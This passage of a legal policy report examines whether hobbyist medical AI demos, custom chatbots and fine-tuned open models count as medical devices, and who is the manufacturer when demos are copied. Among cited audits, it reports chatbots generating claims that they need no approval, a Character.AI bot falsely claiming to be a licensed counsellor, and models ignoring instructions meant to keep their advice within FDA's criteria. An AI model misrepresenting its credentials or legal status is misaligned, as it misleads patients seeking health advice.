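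American courts generally leave enforcement choices to the agencies. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts cannot normally review an agency's refusal to enforce, partly because the agency must decide how to use its resources. It did not decide whether FDA had jurisdiction over the drugs. FDA can likewise take no action against triage agents on Hugging Face for years and then write to a single maker.

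Long inaction can still cause trouble for an agency. For decades, FDA maintained that tests laboratories develop for their own use were medical devices, but it mostly did not enforce the rules against them. When it tried to end that policy with a new rule in 2024, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that such tests are professional services, not devices. A hobbyist could cite that reasoning to support the otherwise weak argument that a hosted demo is a service. But laboratory professionals work under a separate federal law, and nobody supervises the hobbyist.

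At least one state has pursued an individual for giving health advice on a personal website. In 2012 North Carolina's dietetics board investigated Steve Cooksey, a blogger with diabetes who recommended a low-carbohydrate diet. The board's director marked passages of the blog that the board considered unlicensed practice, including personal advice that Cooksey gave readers for free. He also sold coaching, so the blog was not purely a hobby. Cooksey stopped giving individual advice and sued on free speech grounds. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed in 2013, and the board later relaxed its guidelines.

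The complaint against Cooksey came after a nutrition talk at a local church, where Cooksey had disagreed with the speaker. A single complaint can lead a regulator to act on a private person's web page. A medical demo that answers each visitor individually is closer to Cooksey's free advice than to a general blog post. Cooksey had some success challenging the regulator, but most students would have neither the money nor the reason to do that over a course project.

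## Studies of hosted tools and of what models output

Regulators act so rarely against small makers that it's impossible to tell from enforcement records how many medical demos are online or what they tell people. Some researchers search public sites and stores for medical tools and record how the makers describe them. These descriptions are good evidence of legal status, because all three legal systems start from what the maker says a product is for. Other researchers put medical questions to models and study the answers, which are better evidence of danger but affect legal status only indirectly.

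### What makers write on Hugging Face

Nobody appears to have counted the medical demos on Hugging Face, or how many of them claim to diagnose, carry a disclaimer or name a responsible person. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) collected data that could be used for such a count, but they searched it for references to the EU's AI Act. The data consisted of descriptions of public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, including about 1.46 million Spaces. They found 171 Spaces that mentioned the Act, two-thirds of them tools or reference material about it. Of the 171, 57 had a statement about their own compliance or about who was responsible for it, or about one in 25,000 of all Spaces.

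The AI Act isn't device law, and a maker can comply with a law without naming it. But when makers on the site do mention legal duties, they often pass them on to users in a single sentence. One maker tells users in the EU that their use of a model is subject to EU rules. Such a sentence has very little effect under device law, because a manufacturer's duties stay with the manufacturer, and a patient typing in symptoms can't realistically take them over.

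Visitors don't do much policing either. Only about 2% of Spaces had any discussion thread. Across the whole site, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 threads that alleged a breach of the AI Act. One user opened ten of them, and none concerned a Space.

Models may have slightly better documentation than demos. About 60 of the 100 Hugging Face model descriptions covered in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) listed uses that the models' makers ruled out. But a hobbyist who builds a demo on one of those models writes a new page, which may not repeat the warning.

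### Some real postings

A few postings show how much the wording matters. They are illustrations and can't show what is typical.

In a launch announcement on Hugging Face's forum, a maker invites people to upload a chest X-ray and receive "instant pneumonia detection", an automatically written radiology report and a risk level. The maker describes the demo as "Built for real-world use" and lists "Emergency triage support" among its uses. The announcement has no disclaimer, so it is close to version C, the student's X-ray reader, without the "research only" line.

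A regulator would easily recognise this demo's medical purpose. It analyses a medical image to find a disease, which rules out FDA's decision support exclusion, and its maker has more or less written down a medical intent. "Triage" is also on MHRA's list of words that suggest a medical purpose. The demo looks like a device under EU law too, but there may be no commercial activity, because the maker mentions no price and asks doctors and engineers for feedback.

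Another Hugging Face account lists a demo with the description "Diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-ray images", which uses the same verb as the statutes. The demo dates from November 2024 and was "asleep", meaning the platform had paused it for lack of visitors. A visitor can normally wake a sleeping demo by opening it, so the maker is probably still making it available in the legal sense.

The descriptions in Hugging Face's *Biomedical Demos*, a collection of eight demos last updated in December 2023, are more careful. One demo outlines the lungs and heart on a chest X-ray, another outlines the airways on a CT scan, and a third removes faces from scan files. None of these descriptions mentions a disease or a patient's care. A regulator would struggle to find a medical purpose in the descriptions alone, though the same software would probably be a medical device if someone offered it to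 surgeons for planning operations. Three of the eight demos were running, and the rest showed errors. Hobby projects often break when nobody maintains them, which probably limits the harm they do.

In another forum thread, a self-taught student presents a demo that marks regions on "any X-ray, MRI or scan" and exports them for use in AI training data. Another user, writing with a language model's help, advised labeling the demo for research and education only and avoiding phrases such as "diagnostic segmentation". This is good advice here, because preparing training data is not a medical purpose and the label would match what the program does. The same label on the pneumonia demo would contradict the rest of its announcement. The long reply covers privacy, file formats and accuracy measures, but it does not mention device law.

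### Audits of chatbot and app stores

Researchers have studied the custom chatbots in OpenAI's store more than any other tools similar to hosted demos. A maker writes instructions for ChatGPT, gives the result a name and description, and publishes it, while OpenAI supplies and runs the model.

Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep*, searched the store in September 2024 with 21 terms such as "doctor", "therapist" and "cancer". They found 1,055 health chatbots, which people had used in more than 360,000 conversations. They left out chatbots whose makers described them as solely for academic research, which are the ones with the best claim to be outside device law.

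Makers aimed 589 of the chatbots at patients, 128 at health professionals and 338 at both. The American exclusion for decision support covers only recommendations to professionals, so it could not fully cover the 927 chatbots that serve patients, if they make recommendations. Many probably don't, because over half of the sample concerned psychology, where a chatbot may only offer conversation or general information.

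A professional title appeared in the name or description of 624 chatbots, including 170 therapists, 104 doctors and 66 nurses. One maker offered an "AI doctor for personal health assistance and potential diagnosis". The most popular chatbot, with more than 200,000 conversations, was called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)". Three of the ten most-used chatbots had a disclaimer of this kind in their names or descriptions. Such a disclaimer might help a maker a little with FDA, but Illinois restricts AI therapy whether or not the maker calls it medical.

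Chu and colleagues checked American, EU and Australian lists of AI medical devices and found none of the 1,055 chatbots on them. The chatbots' absence doesn't prove that any broke the law, since purely informational chatbots and some low-risk devices need no approval. When the team asked the ten most-used chatbots about their own status, two refused to answer and seven generated arguments that they didn't need approval. These answers have no legal value, but a visitor could easily mistake them for the maker's considered position.

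In January 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood carried out a larger audit, *Do No Harm?* (2026). They searched with 171 medical keywords and found 6,233 medical chatbots after removing irrelevant results. They searched far more widely than the earlier audit did, so the higher count doesn't show a sixfold increase. Of the chatbots they found, 86% had fewer than 100 conversations, while 15 chatbots had more than 100,000.

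The researchers then examined 1,500 of the chatbots in detail, including the 1,000 most used. A second AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each chatbot's name, description and suggested questions with OpenAI's usage policies. Human reviewers checked a fifth of the results and agreed with about nine in ten. Overall, 49.8% of the chatbots appeared to break the policies. The rate was 54.3% among the most popular and 33.6% among the least popular, so the makers of popular chatbots don't seem to be more careful. A policy breach is not in itself a breach of device law, and the policies also cover matters such as privacy and scams, but OpenAI's restriction on tailored medical advice overlaps heavily with the device definitions.

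The team also asked each of the 1,500 chatbots a diagnostic question from a set of medical exam questions, five times. Only five refused, saying they could not give medical advice. About a quarter scored 0.8 or less for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Users' ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy, so a regulator couldn't use poor reviews to find the dangerous chatbots.

It is often unclear who is behind these chatbots. One account had published 690 of them, while more than half of all the chatbots were their maker's only medical one. Ogundoyin and colleagues note that the store shows nothing about the makers' identity or expertise. The audits' closest measure of whether anyone takes responsibility is perhaps whether a chatbot links to a working privacy policy. Of the 170 chatbots that could send data to outside services, only 73 linked to a policy that opened.

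App stores, which collect more information about makers, also contain unapproved tools. *Value in app store metadata and user reviews* covers 1,187 apps related to Parkinson's disease and dementia, of which 26, about 2%, claimed in their descriptions to have device certification. Most of the others may not need certification. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* describes a clearer case, a blood pressure app from a Hong Kong company that the paper calls unapproved and unsafe. The app included a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor" that could suggest diagnoses and treatments. It had more than 5 million estimated downloads by June 2024 and ranked among the 50 most popular health apps in the five largest EU countries.

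### Whether a prompt can keep a model within FDA's criteria

The regulatory status of the student's version B, which suggests diagnoses to clinicians, depends on whether it meets the four American criteria for decision support software. That depends partly on how the model phrases its answers, and the obvious way to control the phrasing is to write the criteria into the model's instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output*, tested whether this works.

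The team used GPT-4 and Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta. Weissman explains the method in an interview in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. The team wrote messages as a clinician might, giving the details of a case, asking for advice and then asking again as the case developed. The instructions drew on FDA's guidance and gave the model one or more examples of answers that would not make it a device. Because a model can answer the same message differently, the team ran every combination five times and recorded how many answers met the criteria.

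Despite the examples, both models gave device-like advice in a broad range of medical situations, especially emergencies. For a patient with a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling the emergency services, giving aspirin and giving oxygen. Llama-3 also suggested inserting an intravenous line. A bystander could call the emergency services and give aspirin, but giving oxygen and inserting a line need training and equipment.

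The emergency result is partly a product of the rules. Urgent advice fails FDA's fourth criterion, so almost any useful answer to an emergency question is device-like, however cautiously the model words it. Weissman questions whether FDA has good evidence that clinicians can't review such advice in time. The experiment also predates FDA's January 2026 change on single recommendations, so fewer of the non-urgent answers would probably worry FDA today.

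"Device-like" doesn't mean that GPT-4 is a device, because the experiment measured output and the statutory definition depends on intended use. The result matters more for a hobbyist than for OpenAI, because the student's page already has a medical purpose and the student is relying on an exclusion that requires the software to behave in a particular way. A line in the instructions is weak assurance that it will. It would be safer to have ordinary code check each reply and block any that names only one diagnosis or concerns an emergency.

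No one appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Newer models generally follow instructions better, so they might stay within the criteria more often, but that's a guess. The audit of OpenAI's store in January 2026 gives some indirect evidence against relying on that guess. Nearly all the chatbots answered the diagnostic question, although their makers had not instructed them to follow FDA's criteria.

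### Disappearing disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that models had largely stopped giving medical disclaimers, so makers who assume the underlying model will warn visitors may be wrong. Between February and April 2025, the team tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin, submitting each one three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

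The share of answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added most of its disclaimers to answers about mental health. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, at 2.5%.

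For images, the reported average share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers and to more than a quarter of the others. The other three models added almost none, so the average across the four should be closer to 10%. Disclaimers did decline in most companies' models, but less uniformly than the reported average suggests.

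The tests used the models through their programming interfaces, as demos that run on a rented model do, and added no instructions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that longer conversations might produce different results, and the newest models they tested are well over a year old. Even so, demo makers can print a fixed warning on the page whatever the model does.

*Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a Character.AI "therapist" that claimed to be a licensed counsellor. A small disclaimer below told visitors to treat everything the chatbot said as fiction, but a visitor could easily read the claim and miss the disclaimer.

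### Chatbots and people without medical training

Version A, the student's triage chatbot, has to work for people who don't know which of their symptoms matter. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports a randomised trial of chatbots in this role, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Nearly 1,300 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or their usual source, which was mostly a search engine.

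Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time and chose the right action a little over 56% of the time. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. The comparison group identified the condition more than 40% of the time. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users were no better than the comparison group at choosing the right action.

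People tended to leave out important details, and small differences in wording changed the advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly having the worst headache ever and got the correct advice to seek immediate help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got advice to lie down in a dark, quiet room, which could have killed a real patient.

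The participants were acting out scenarios and were not ill, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024. A sick person might describe symptoms more or less fully. The senior researcher, Adam Mahdi, thinks the models had the medical knowledge and that communication was the problem. If he is right, a stronger model would help only if it were better at getting the facts from users.

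These findings affect whether the student could show that version A works, but not whether it is a device. A hobbyist usually tests a triage demo by typing in a complete textbook case, which resembles the condition in which the models scored 95%. A manufacturer with full duties would need evidence from the intended users. The trial also supports the agentic design, since a program that asks about the onset of a headache doesn't depend on the visitor to mention it. But asking for those details also makes the program look more like a medical device.

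### When the output goes beyond the stated purpose

These experiments are hard to fit into device law, which starts with what the maker says about a product. A model can give a visitor a diagnosis even if its maker honestly describes the demo as an information tool. Such output matters most in the United States, where a maker's knowledge of how people use a product can be evidence of intent.

That gives hobbyists a bad incentive. A student who tests version B 50 times and sees it issue treatment orders knows that it does so, unlike a student who never tests it. The law does little to reward the careful student, but that isn't a good reason to skip testing, because a dangerous demo exposes its maker to other claims.

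Some critics want regulators to give more weight to what a model does, as participants in MHRA's AI Airlock workshop did. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that regulators should treat models with therapy-like functions as medical devices. Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, already includes diagnosis from symptoms, whatever the company says, and that FDA should step in.

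A function test based only on output would be hard to limit. Science News reports that ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, so such a test would make nearly every capable general model a device. It would also need a threshold, because the experiment on FDA's criteria measured the proportion of answers that were device-like, and no statute specifies whether one in five is enough. A maker could not know a demo's legal status before publishing it, and that status might change when the model's owner updated the model.

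For these reasons, the stated purpose is probably still the better starting point, with output as supporting evidence. Output would count most against makers whose own pages already hint at a medical use. For example, the pneumonia demo's written report would confirm what its maker advertised. The case against a general summariser that occasionally offers a diagnosis would need much more evidence.

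### Why agentic demos widen the gap

Makers of agentic demos have a harder time accurately describing what visitors will receive. The maker of a plain chatbot can read a sample of its replies, but an agent chooses each question or search based on what it has found so far. Two visitors with similar complaints may therefore go through different steps. An early error can also affect everything that follows. If the model mistakes a brain bleed for a migraine in the first step, it may search for migraine guidelines and return well-sourced advice on the wrong condition.

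Agents also retrieve material their makers have never seen. In the January 2026 audit, 71% of the medical chatbots in OpenAI's store could search the web. A maker's description may have been accurate at publication, but search results change without any edit to the page.

*Tell Me* (2025) describes a mental well-being demo on Hugging Face. One AI agent analyses the visitor's conversation for emotions and concerns, a second turns the analysis into a seven-day self-care routine, and a third writes a guided meditation, which the program converts to audio. The paper presents the system as a space for reflection and not a substitute for therapy. A plan for better sleep would fit that description, but a personal plan based on a conversation about depression or addiction, which were both among the test topics, is much closer to treatment.

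Ten adults rated the demo's chatbot, but the paper presents the planner only as a working demonstration with a case study, so the part most likely to go beyond the stated purpose was tested least. Visitors can also choose which company's model powers the chatbot, so the maker's description may be applied to a model the maker never tried.

The same demo shows how a maker can narrow the gap. Before the chatbot replies, the program checks the message for signs of self-harm. If it finds any, it follows a fixed procedure to direct the visitor to crisis help instead of letting the model write freely. The student could do the same in version A for chest pain or a sudden severe headache. Each fixed step makes the agent less flexible but its description more reliable. None of the experiments on legal criteria, disclaimers or lay users tested an agent that searches and calls tools by itself, so no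 one knows how many fixed steps would be enough.

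## Open weights and copied demos: who counts as the manufacturer

A student can build fixed safety steps into a triage agent, but those steps protect only people who use the student's own page. Anyone can copy the page, remove the steps and publish the result, and someone else made the underlying model. A regulator could therefore act against several people over a dangerous copy. Under device law, responsibility depends mainly on who gave the product its medical purpose and who supplied it.

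### Five people behind one triage page

Suppose version A, the triage chatbot for the public, came about as follows. Google published MedGemma. A doctor who programs as a hobby fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a few thousand conversations between doctors and patients, and uploaded the result. The student wrote the instructions and built the web page. A visitor copied the page, deleted the "research only" line and published the copy under a new name. A small clinic then linked to the copy from its website so patients could try it before phoning.

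A language model fine-tuned or modified for a specific medical purpose might be a device under American or European rules, according to *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025). MedGemma is a hard case even before anyone fine-tunes it, because Google built it for medicine. Google can argue that it supplies a component and leaves the medical product to others. The Johner Institute says that open-source software intended for developing medical devices falls outside the EU definition of a device. American registration rules exempt component makers who would not otherwise have to register.

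But Google also advertises how people use its health models. Google's *Real-world clinical applications* features cervical cancer screening in Zambia and an offline version of MedGemma for health workers in rural Uganda, and FDA can treat promotional material as evidence of intent. This evidence looks thin because other organisations built those tools, but it is more than anyone could cite against the developer of an ordinary chatbot model.

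Training on medical conversations is not a statement of purpose, so the fine-tuner's position depends on how the model's page describes it. "A model for studying medical dialogue" suggests research, while "decides who needs an ambulance" is a medical purpose in all three regulatory systems. The fine-tuner can still argue that a file of parameters is not a finished product, because it does nothing until someone runs it. That argument is weakest in Great Britain, where MHRA guidance can cover even source code if it comes with everything needed to install it. A model page with a few lines of ready-made code arguably meets that condition.

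The student stated the purpose and supplied a working program, which makes the student the clearest manufacturer in the chain, subject to the EU's commercial activity condition. The visitor who published the copy is in much the same position, because they deleted the "research only" line, which was the best evidence of a non-medical purpose, and chose the new name themselves. A visitor who keeps a copy private and enters only their own symptoms has not supplied it to anyone.

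The clinic is mainly a user. It comes closer to being a manufacturer if it copies the page to its own account, adds a logo and rewrites the instructions. In the United States, FDA's 2022 software policy does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they make or alter software solely for their own practice. In the EU, such a clinic might argue that it made the tool itself and claim the in-house exemption. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) concludes that a hospital that downloads a published model for outlining organs on CT scans must show that its own installation complies with the AI Act.

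Patients could also sue the clinic for negligence. English courts ask whether other clinicians skilled in the field would accept the practice and whether it withstands logical analysis, as Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021) explain in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*. Few clinicians would defend sending patients to an anonymous page that nobody has tested.

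| Person | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Unlikely to be the manufacturer | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Fine-tuner | Possibly, if the model page claims a medical use | Probably no duties without a business | Possibly, if the page also explains how to run the model |
| Student who builds the page | Yes | Probably no duties | Yes, if the agent is a device |
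| Visitor who publishes a copy | Yes | Probably no duties | Yes, if the copy is a device |
| Clinic | No, if it only uses the tool | No, unless it alters the tool or offers it as its own | Same as the EU |

### Article 16 and altered copies

EU law has a specific rule for people who change someone else's device. Under Article 16 of the European Union's MDR, a distributor, an importer or any other person takes on a manufacturer's duties by doing any of the following:

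- making a device available on the market under their own name or trade mark
- changing the intended purpose of a device that is already on the market or in service
- modifying such a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

Suppose a start-up publishes the code of a CE-marked triage agent for adults. A rival that puts its own logo on a copy becomes a manufacturer, unless it is a distributor or importer with an agreement that keeps the start-up responsible and names it on the label. A company that rewrites the instructions to cover children also becomes a manufacturer, because it has changed the intended purpose. Replacing the model with a cheaper one may well affect compliance, and so have the same result, because the notified body assessed the old model. An agentic demo has more parts that someone can replace. For example, changing one line of code can switch its guideline search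 to an open web search, which can change most of its advice.

Translating the manufacturer's information for users does not count as a modification, but a distributor who translates it must still have a certified quality system and give the manufacturer and the national authority 28 days' notice. Translating the instructions given to the model is riskier, because the model may give different advice in another language. Article 16 also exempts a person who adapts a device for one patient without changing its purpose, such as a nurse who sets up a certified app in larger type.

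The rule works differently when the original is a hobby project. A student's free demo has probably never been on the market in the legal sense, so altering it does not trigger the second or third condition. But a company that copies the demo and offers it to customers is a manufacturer under the ordinary definition and has a manufacturer's duties, even though the student has none.

The reverse case, in which a hobbyist alters the start-up's certified agent and posts it for free, is less clear. The second and third conditions seem to apply, because they cover any person and do not mention commercial activity. But the hobbyist's resulting duties would mostly begin when a manufacturer places a device on the market or puts it into service, so the commercial condition would matter again. No court appears to have decided the point. The more lenient reading fits the rest of the MDR better.

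Article 16 also applies in Northern Ireland. In Great Britain, the definition of a manufacturer has a similar effect, and it covers people who supply a product for free. American rules define a "remanufacturer" as someone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use.

The AI Act has its own version of the rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to an example called MedScan AI, a diagnostic classifier with a German distributor. If the distributor rebrands the product, it becomes the "provider", the Act's equivalent of a manufacturer, and the original company becomes its supplier. The paper criticizes the Act for leaving the product "compliant yet ungoverned at the agent layer", because the Act's duties mostly concern a system's design and documentation, not what it retrieves while running.

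### What Google's terms pass down the chain

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) cover MedGemma and Google's other open health models. They count offering a model's functions through a web page as distribution, so the student distributes MedGemma even though no visitor downloads it. The student must give recipients a copy of the terms, include Google's use restrictions in any agreement with users, and mark any files the student has changed.

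The student must also seek authorisation from a health regulator "when applicable". This most naturally means whatever approval the law already requires, so Google would not require the student to seek authorisation in the EU for a free demo that falls outside the MDR.

Google's terms ban any use that could lead a regulator to deem Google the manufacturer of a medical device. Google can end the agreement if it reasonably believes a regulator may do so, even if the user has broken no rule, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and every model derived from it. Users must also cover Google's costs, including those of regulatory proceedings, if the proceedings arise from a breach of the terms or from an injury their use caused. The student has also made a similar promise to Hugging Face.

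Google's separate *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans unlicensed medical practice, misleading claims of health expertise, and automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing in areas such as healthcare. A triage agent that tells someone to stay at home comes close to making such a decision.

Google's terms do not bind a regulator. If Google had stated a medical purpose and supplied a finished device, a contract with a student would not change Google's legal status. Google can use the terms as evidence of what it intended and as a basis for claiming money from people, most of whom could not pay.

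Someone who copies a model can easily drop its terms. One copy of MedGemma that another account uploaded to Hugging Face still shows Google's licence and the request to accept it, and a Gemma demo there includes the notice about the health models, but the next person can delete both. Google's terms apply wherever someone got the model, and they count using it as acceptance, so Google would argue that they bind everyone. A court might doubt that a copier who never saw the terms had agreed to them. Google could then rely on copyright, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects model parameters.

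The copier's position under device law comes from statute, so it stays the same whether or not the copy includes the developer's restrictions on the model's use. If the copy leaves them out, though, the clinic at the end of the chain may never learn that they exist.

Other models carry different restrictions or none. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, compares licences that range from permissive to research-only, and lists the older PMC-LLaMA as research-only. A public triage page would probably break a research-only licence, but someone copying a demo built on a permissively licensed model would have no medical restriction to delete from the licence.

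Google seems stricter about models it runs itself. The forum post *Clarification Needed*, by a developer of a tool for family doctors, quotes a rule that customers of Google's Gemini service may not use it for medical advice or in ways that bring it under device rules. The difference makes legal sense, because a company that runs the model for each patient is closer to supplying the product. Such a company also has more control, since it can cancel an access key and stop every demo that uses it.

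### Chains with no one to answer

Some chains contain no statement of medical purpose. A copier could rename the triage agent "test-7", delete its description, hide the code and share the link in a chat group, and visitors would still get the same advice. In the EU and Great Britain, where the maker's statements define the purpose, a regulator would have little evidence beyond the chatbot's replies, although MHRA's objective observer might still recognise a triage service. If FDA could find the copier, it could consider the program's design and what the copier knew.

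Finding the copier may be the bigger problem. An account name and an email address do not reveal which country someone lives in, and an authority has little power over a person abroad. *Prescribing unapproved medical devices?* (Roberts, Moore and Quigley, 2021) argues that home-built insulin software falls through a "regulatory gap" because its code sits on servers outside the EU. Server location looks like a weak legal test, since the British definition depends on whether someone makes a device available for distribution or use in Great Britain. The argument is stronger as a description of what authorities can do in practice.

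If Hugging Face removes the student's original, published copies stay online until someone reports each one. Downloaded models are harder to control. Google reserves the right to restrict use remotely, but a model on a laptop works without contacting Google. When a person follows a tutorial to run a medical chatbot at home, nobody has supplied a finished product, and the tutorial's author has supplied only instructions. MHRA's position on source code could still cover that author if the tutorial promises diagnoses and includes everything needed to install the program.

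Nobody in such a chain is watching for harm. The Johner Institute points out that open-source software has no seller-buyer relationship through which users can report problems, that monitoring costs continue as long as a product is available, and that projects lose skills when doctoral students leave. A patient can report an injury directly to the FDA, but the agency would have no customer list for a recall and might not be able to tell which version of the page gave the advice. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* describes software that records a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters each time it runs. These fingerprints could show which demos share a faulty model, but only if the demos' makers chose to record them.

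### The precedent of home-built insulin systems

People with type 1 diabetes have shared unapproved medical software for over a decade. In 2014 patients and carers linked continuous glucose monitors to insulin pumps through an algorithm and published the blueprints, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine*. The best-known systems are OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS. The monitor sends glucose readings to a phone or small computer, the program predicts future levels, and the pump adjusts the insulin. Users still enter their meals.

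The makers of AndroidAPS share code and instructions but no installable app. AndroidAPS's *FAQ for loopers* explains that distributing an unapproved device is illegal even if it is free, and that building one for yourself is the only way to avoid the rules. For a hobbyist, this reading is stricter than the MDR, but it is sensible for British users.

Under this approach, the user makes the finished product. Dickson and colleagues find it unclear whether someone who uploads code for the community is a "producer" or "manufacturer" under UK law. They cite an argument from the debate on 3D bioprinting that only the producer of the finished product can be liable, but note that this product would be hard to identify here, since it could be the working system on a patient's body or the complete code with its instructions. They also think users who put so much effort into building a system may have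 accepted some of the risk.

*Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* argues that OpenAPS is unregulated by FDA or any other authority because each user must build it. But the American definition of a device has no exception for home-made ones, so the more likely explanation is that FDA had no distributor to regulate and chose not to pursue patients.

FDA's 2019 public warning fits that explanation. FDA said that companies were illegally marketing unauthorised diabetes devices and components, and that patients were combining products not meant to work together. It had one report of a patient who used an illegally marketed glucose monitor with an unauthorised dosing system and needed medical attention after an insulin overdose. FDA accused companies of breaking the law, but it only advised patients to use devices it had reviewed and to talk to their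 doctors about cost. The diabetes charity JDRF called the warning "not unexpected" and pointed out that a growing number of people had benefited from home-built systems.

Tidepool, a non-profit, then took the Loop code through FDA review. It adopted the code in 2018 and brought it into its existing quality management system, its chief executive told T1D Exchange. Two charities gave $6 million towards the work, according to MedTech Dive. FDA received the application on 17 December 2020 and cleared the app on 23 January 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*.

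Part of the evidence for Tidepool's app came from people who already used Loop at home. Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance*, describe how Tidepool compared the app with Tandem's Control-IQ, a dosing program already on the market, and submitted an observational study with FDA's agreement. FDA also reviewed the app separately from the pump and the glucose monitor. When the app was cleared, no pump maker had a product authorised to work with it, so Tidepool could not launch it. Tidepool now licenses the app to Sequel Med Tech, which sells it as twiist Loop.

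The code is still public, and anyone can modify it. But Tidepool needs new FDA clearance for any significant change to the algorithm in its own product, so clearance covers particular versions that an organisation is responsible for.

The precedent supports a student who publishes source code for others to study or run at home. It gives much less support to a hosted demo, because AndroidAPS users build their own system, while a visitor to version A gets a working program from someone else. The visitor has also done little to accept any risk beyond opening a page and perhaps scrolling past a disclaimer.

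Home-built insulin systems also involve regulated companies and clinicians. The pump and glucose monitor usually come from established manufacturers, a doctor often prescribes them, and users see the effect on their glucose within hours. The communities collect and publish their own data. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a visitor to stay at home, the visitor may get no later reading that reveals the error, and the student may never hear about it. Insulin software is more dangerous in one respect, because it acts on the body without waiting for the user's approval.

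The student would also find it harder to follow Tidepool's route to approval. Tidepool could compare its app with Control-IQ, while the student has no authorised generative AI device to use for comparison. Tidepool also had experienced staff and spent years on the project, which a course project could not match.

The difference between code and a finished product is shrinking, even for insulin-dosing software. AndroidAPS's *Building AAPS* now recommends building the app in a browser, using only a smartphone, but still tells users that they "must not give a copy to others". Building the app this way is not very different from pressing "Duplicate this Space". If building a device for yourself takes a few clicks, an exemption based on the user's effort becomes harder to justify.

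### Proposed remedies

Regulators could judge a program by what it does, not what its maker calls it. This would work best for the page called "test-7", since deleting a title removes evidence of the page's purpose without making it safer for patients. But a function test does not identify the manufacturer. If regulators applied it to the whole chain, they might classify a model as a device even though its developer never meant it for patients, or do the same to a private program that was never supplied to anyone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants FDA to clarify that using generative AI does not by itself make software a device. A narrower test would cover the function of a published page, including its instructions to the model, but not the model itself.

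Hosting platforms are the obvious candidates for duties about copies, because copying happens on their systems. A platform could show the original maker's statement of purpose on every copy. If it removed a demo for safety reasons, it could also check the copies and warn their owners. EU law leaves some room for this despite its ban on general monitoring. In a 2019 case about defamatory Facebook posts, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order a host to remove content identical to a post that a court has declared illegal. They can also order it to remove equivalent content if the host doesn't have to make its own assessment.

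An exact copy of a triage agent would fit that ruling fairly well, but a copy with rewritten instructions would not, because it would need a new assessment. Heavier duties could lead platforms to delete harmless research pages and makers to move to smaller sites. Even so, a duty to follow up copies of a page already known to be dangerous looks like the least burdensome of these remedies, and it would help most with copies that stay online after the original is removed.

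*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers have asked FDA to hold technology companies responsible for generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Doctors have an interest in that answer, and their comments concern devices generally, not free demos. But the reasoning also applies to open models, because one developer can test a model once for thousands of later users, and only the developer knows what went into it. *MeditronFO* found that the pretraining data was undisclosed for every major open-weight model that earlier medical projects had built on.

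Holding developers fully liable would go too far, because Google can't control what the student writes or what the copier deletes, and a company that faced claims over every copy might stop releasing open models. A duty to provide information is easier to defend. In the EU, the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and inform the companies that build on them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, although it relaxes these duties for many open-source models. FDA's idea of a voluntary master file for each model would serve a similar purpose. Neither measure would help with an anonymous copier who files nothing.

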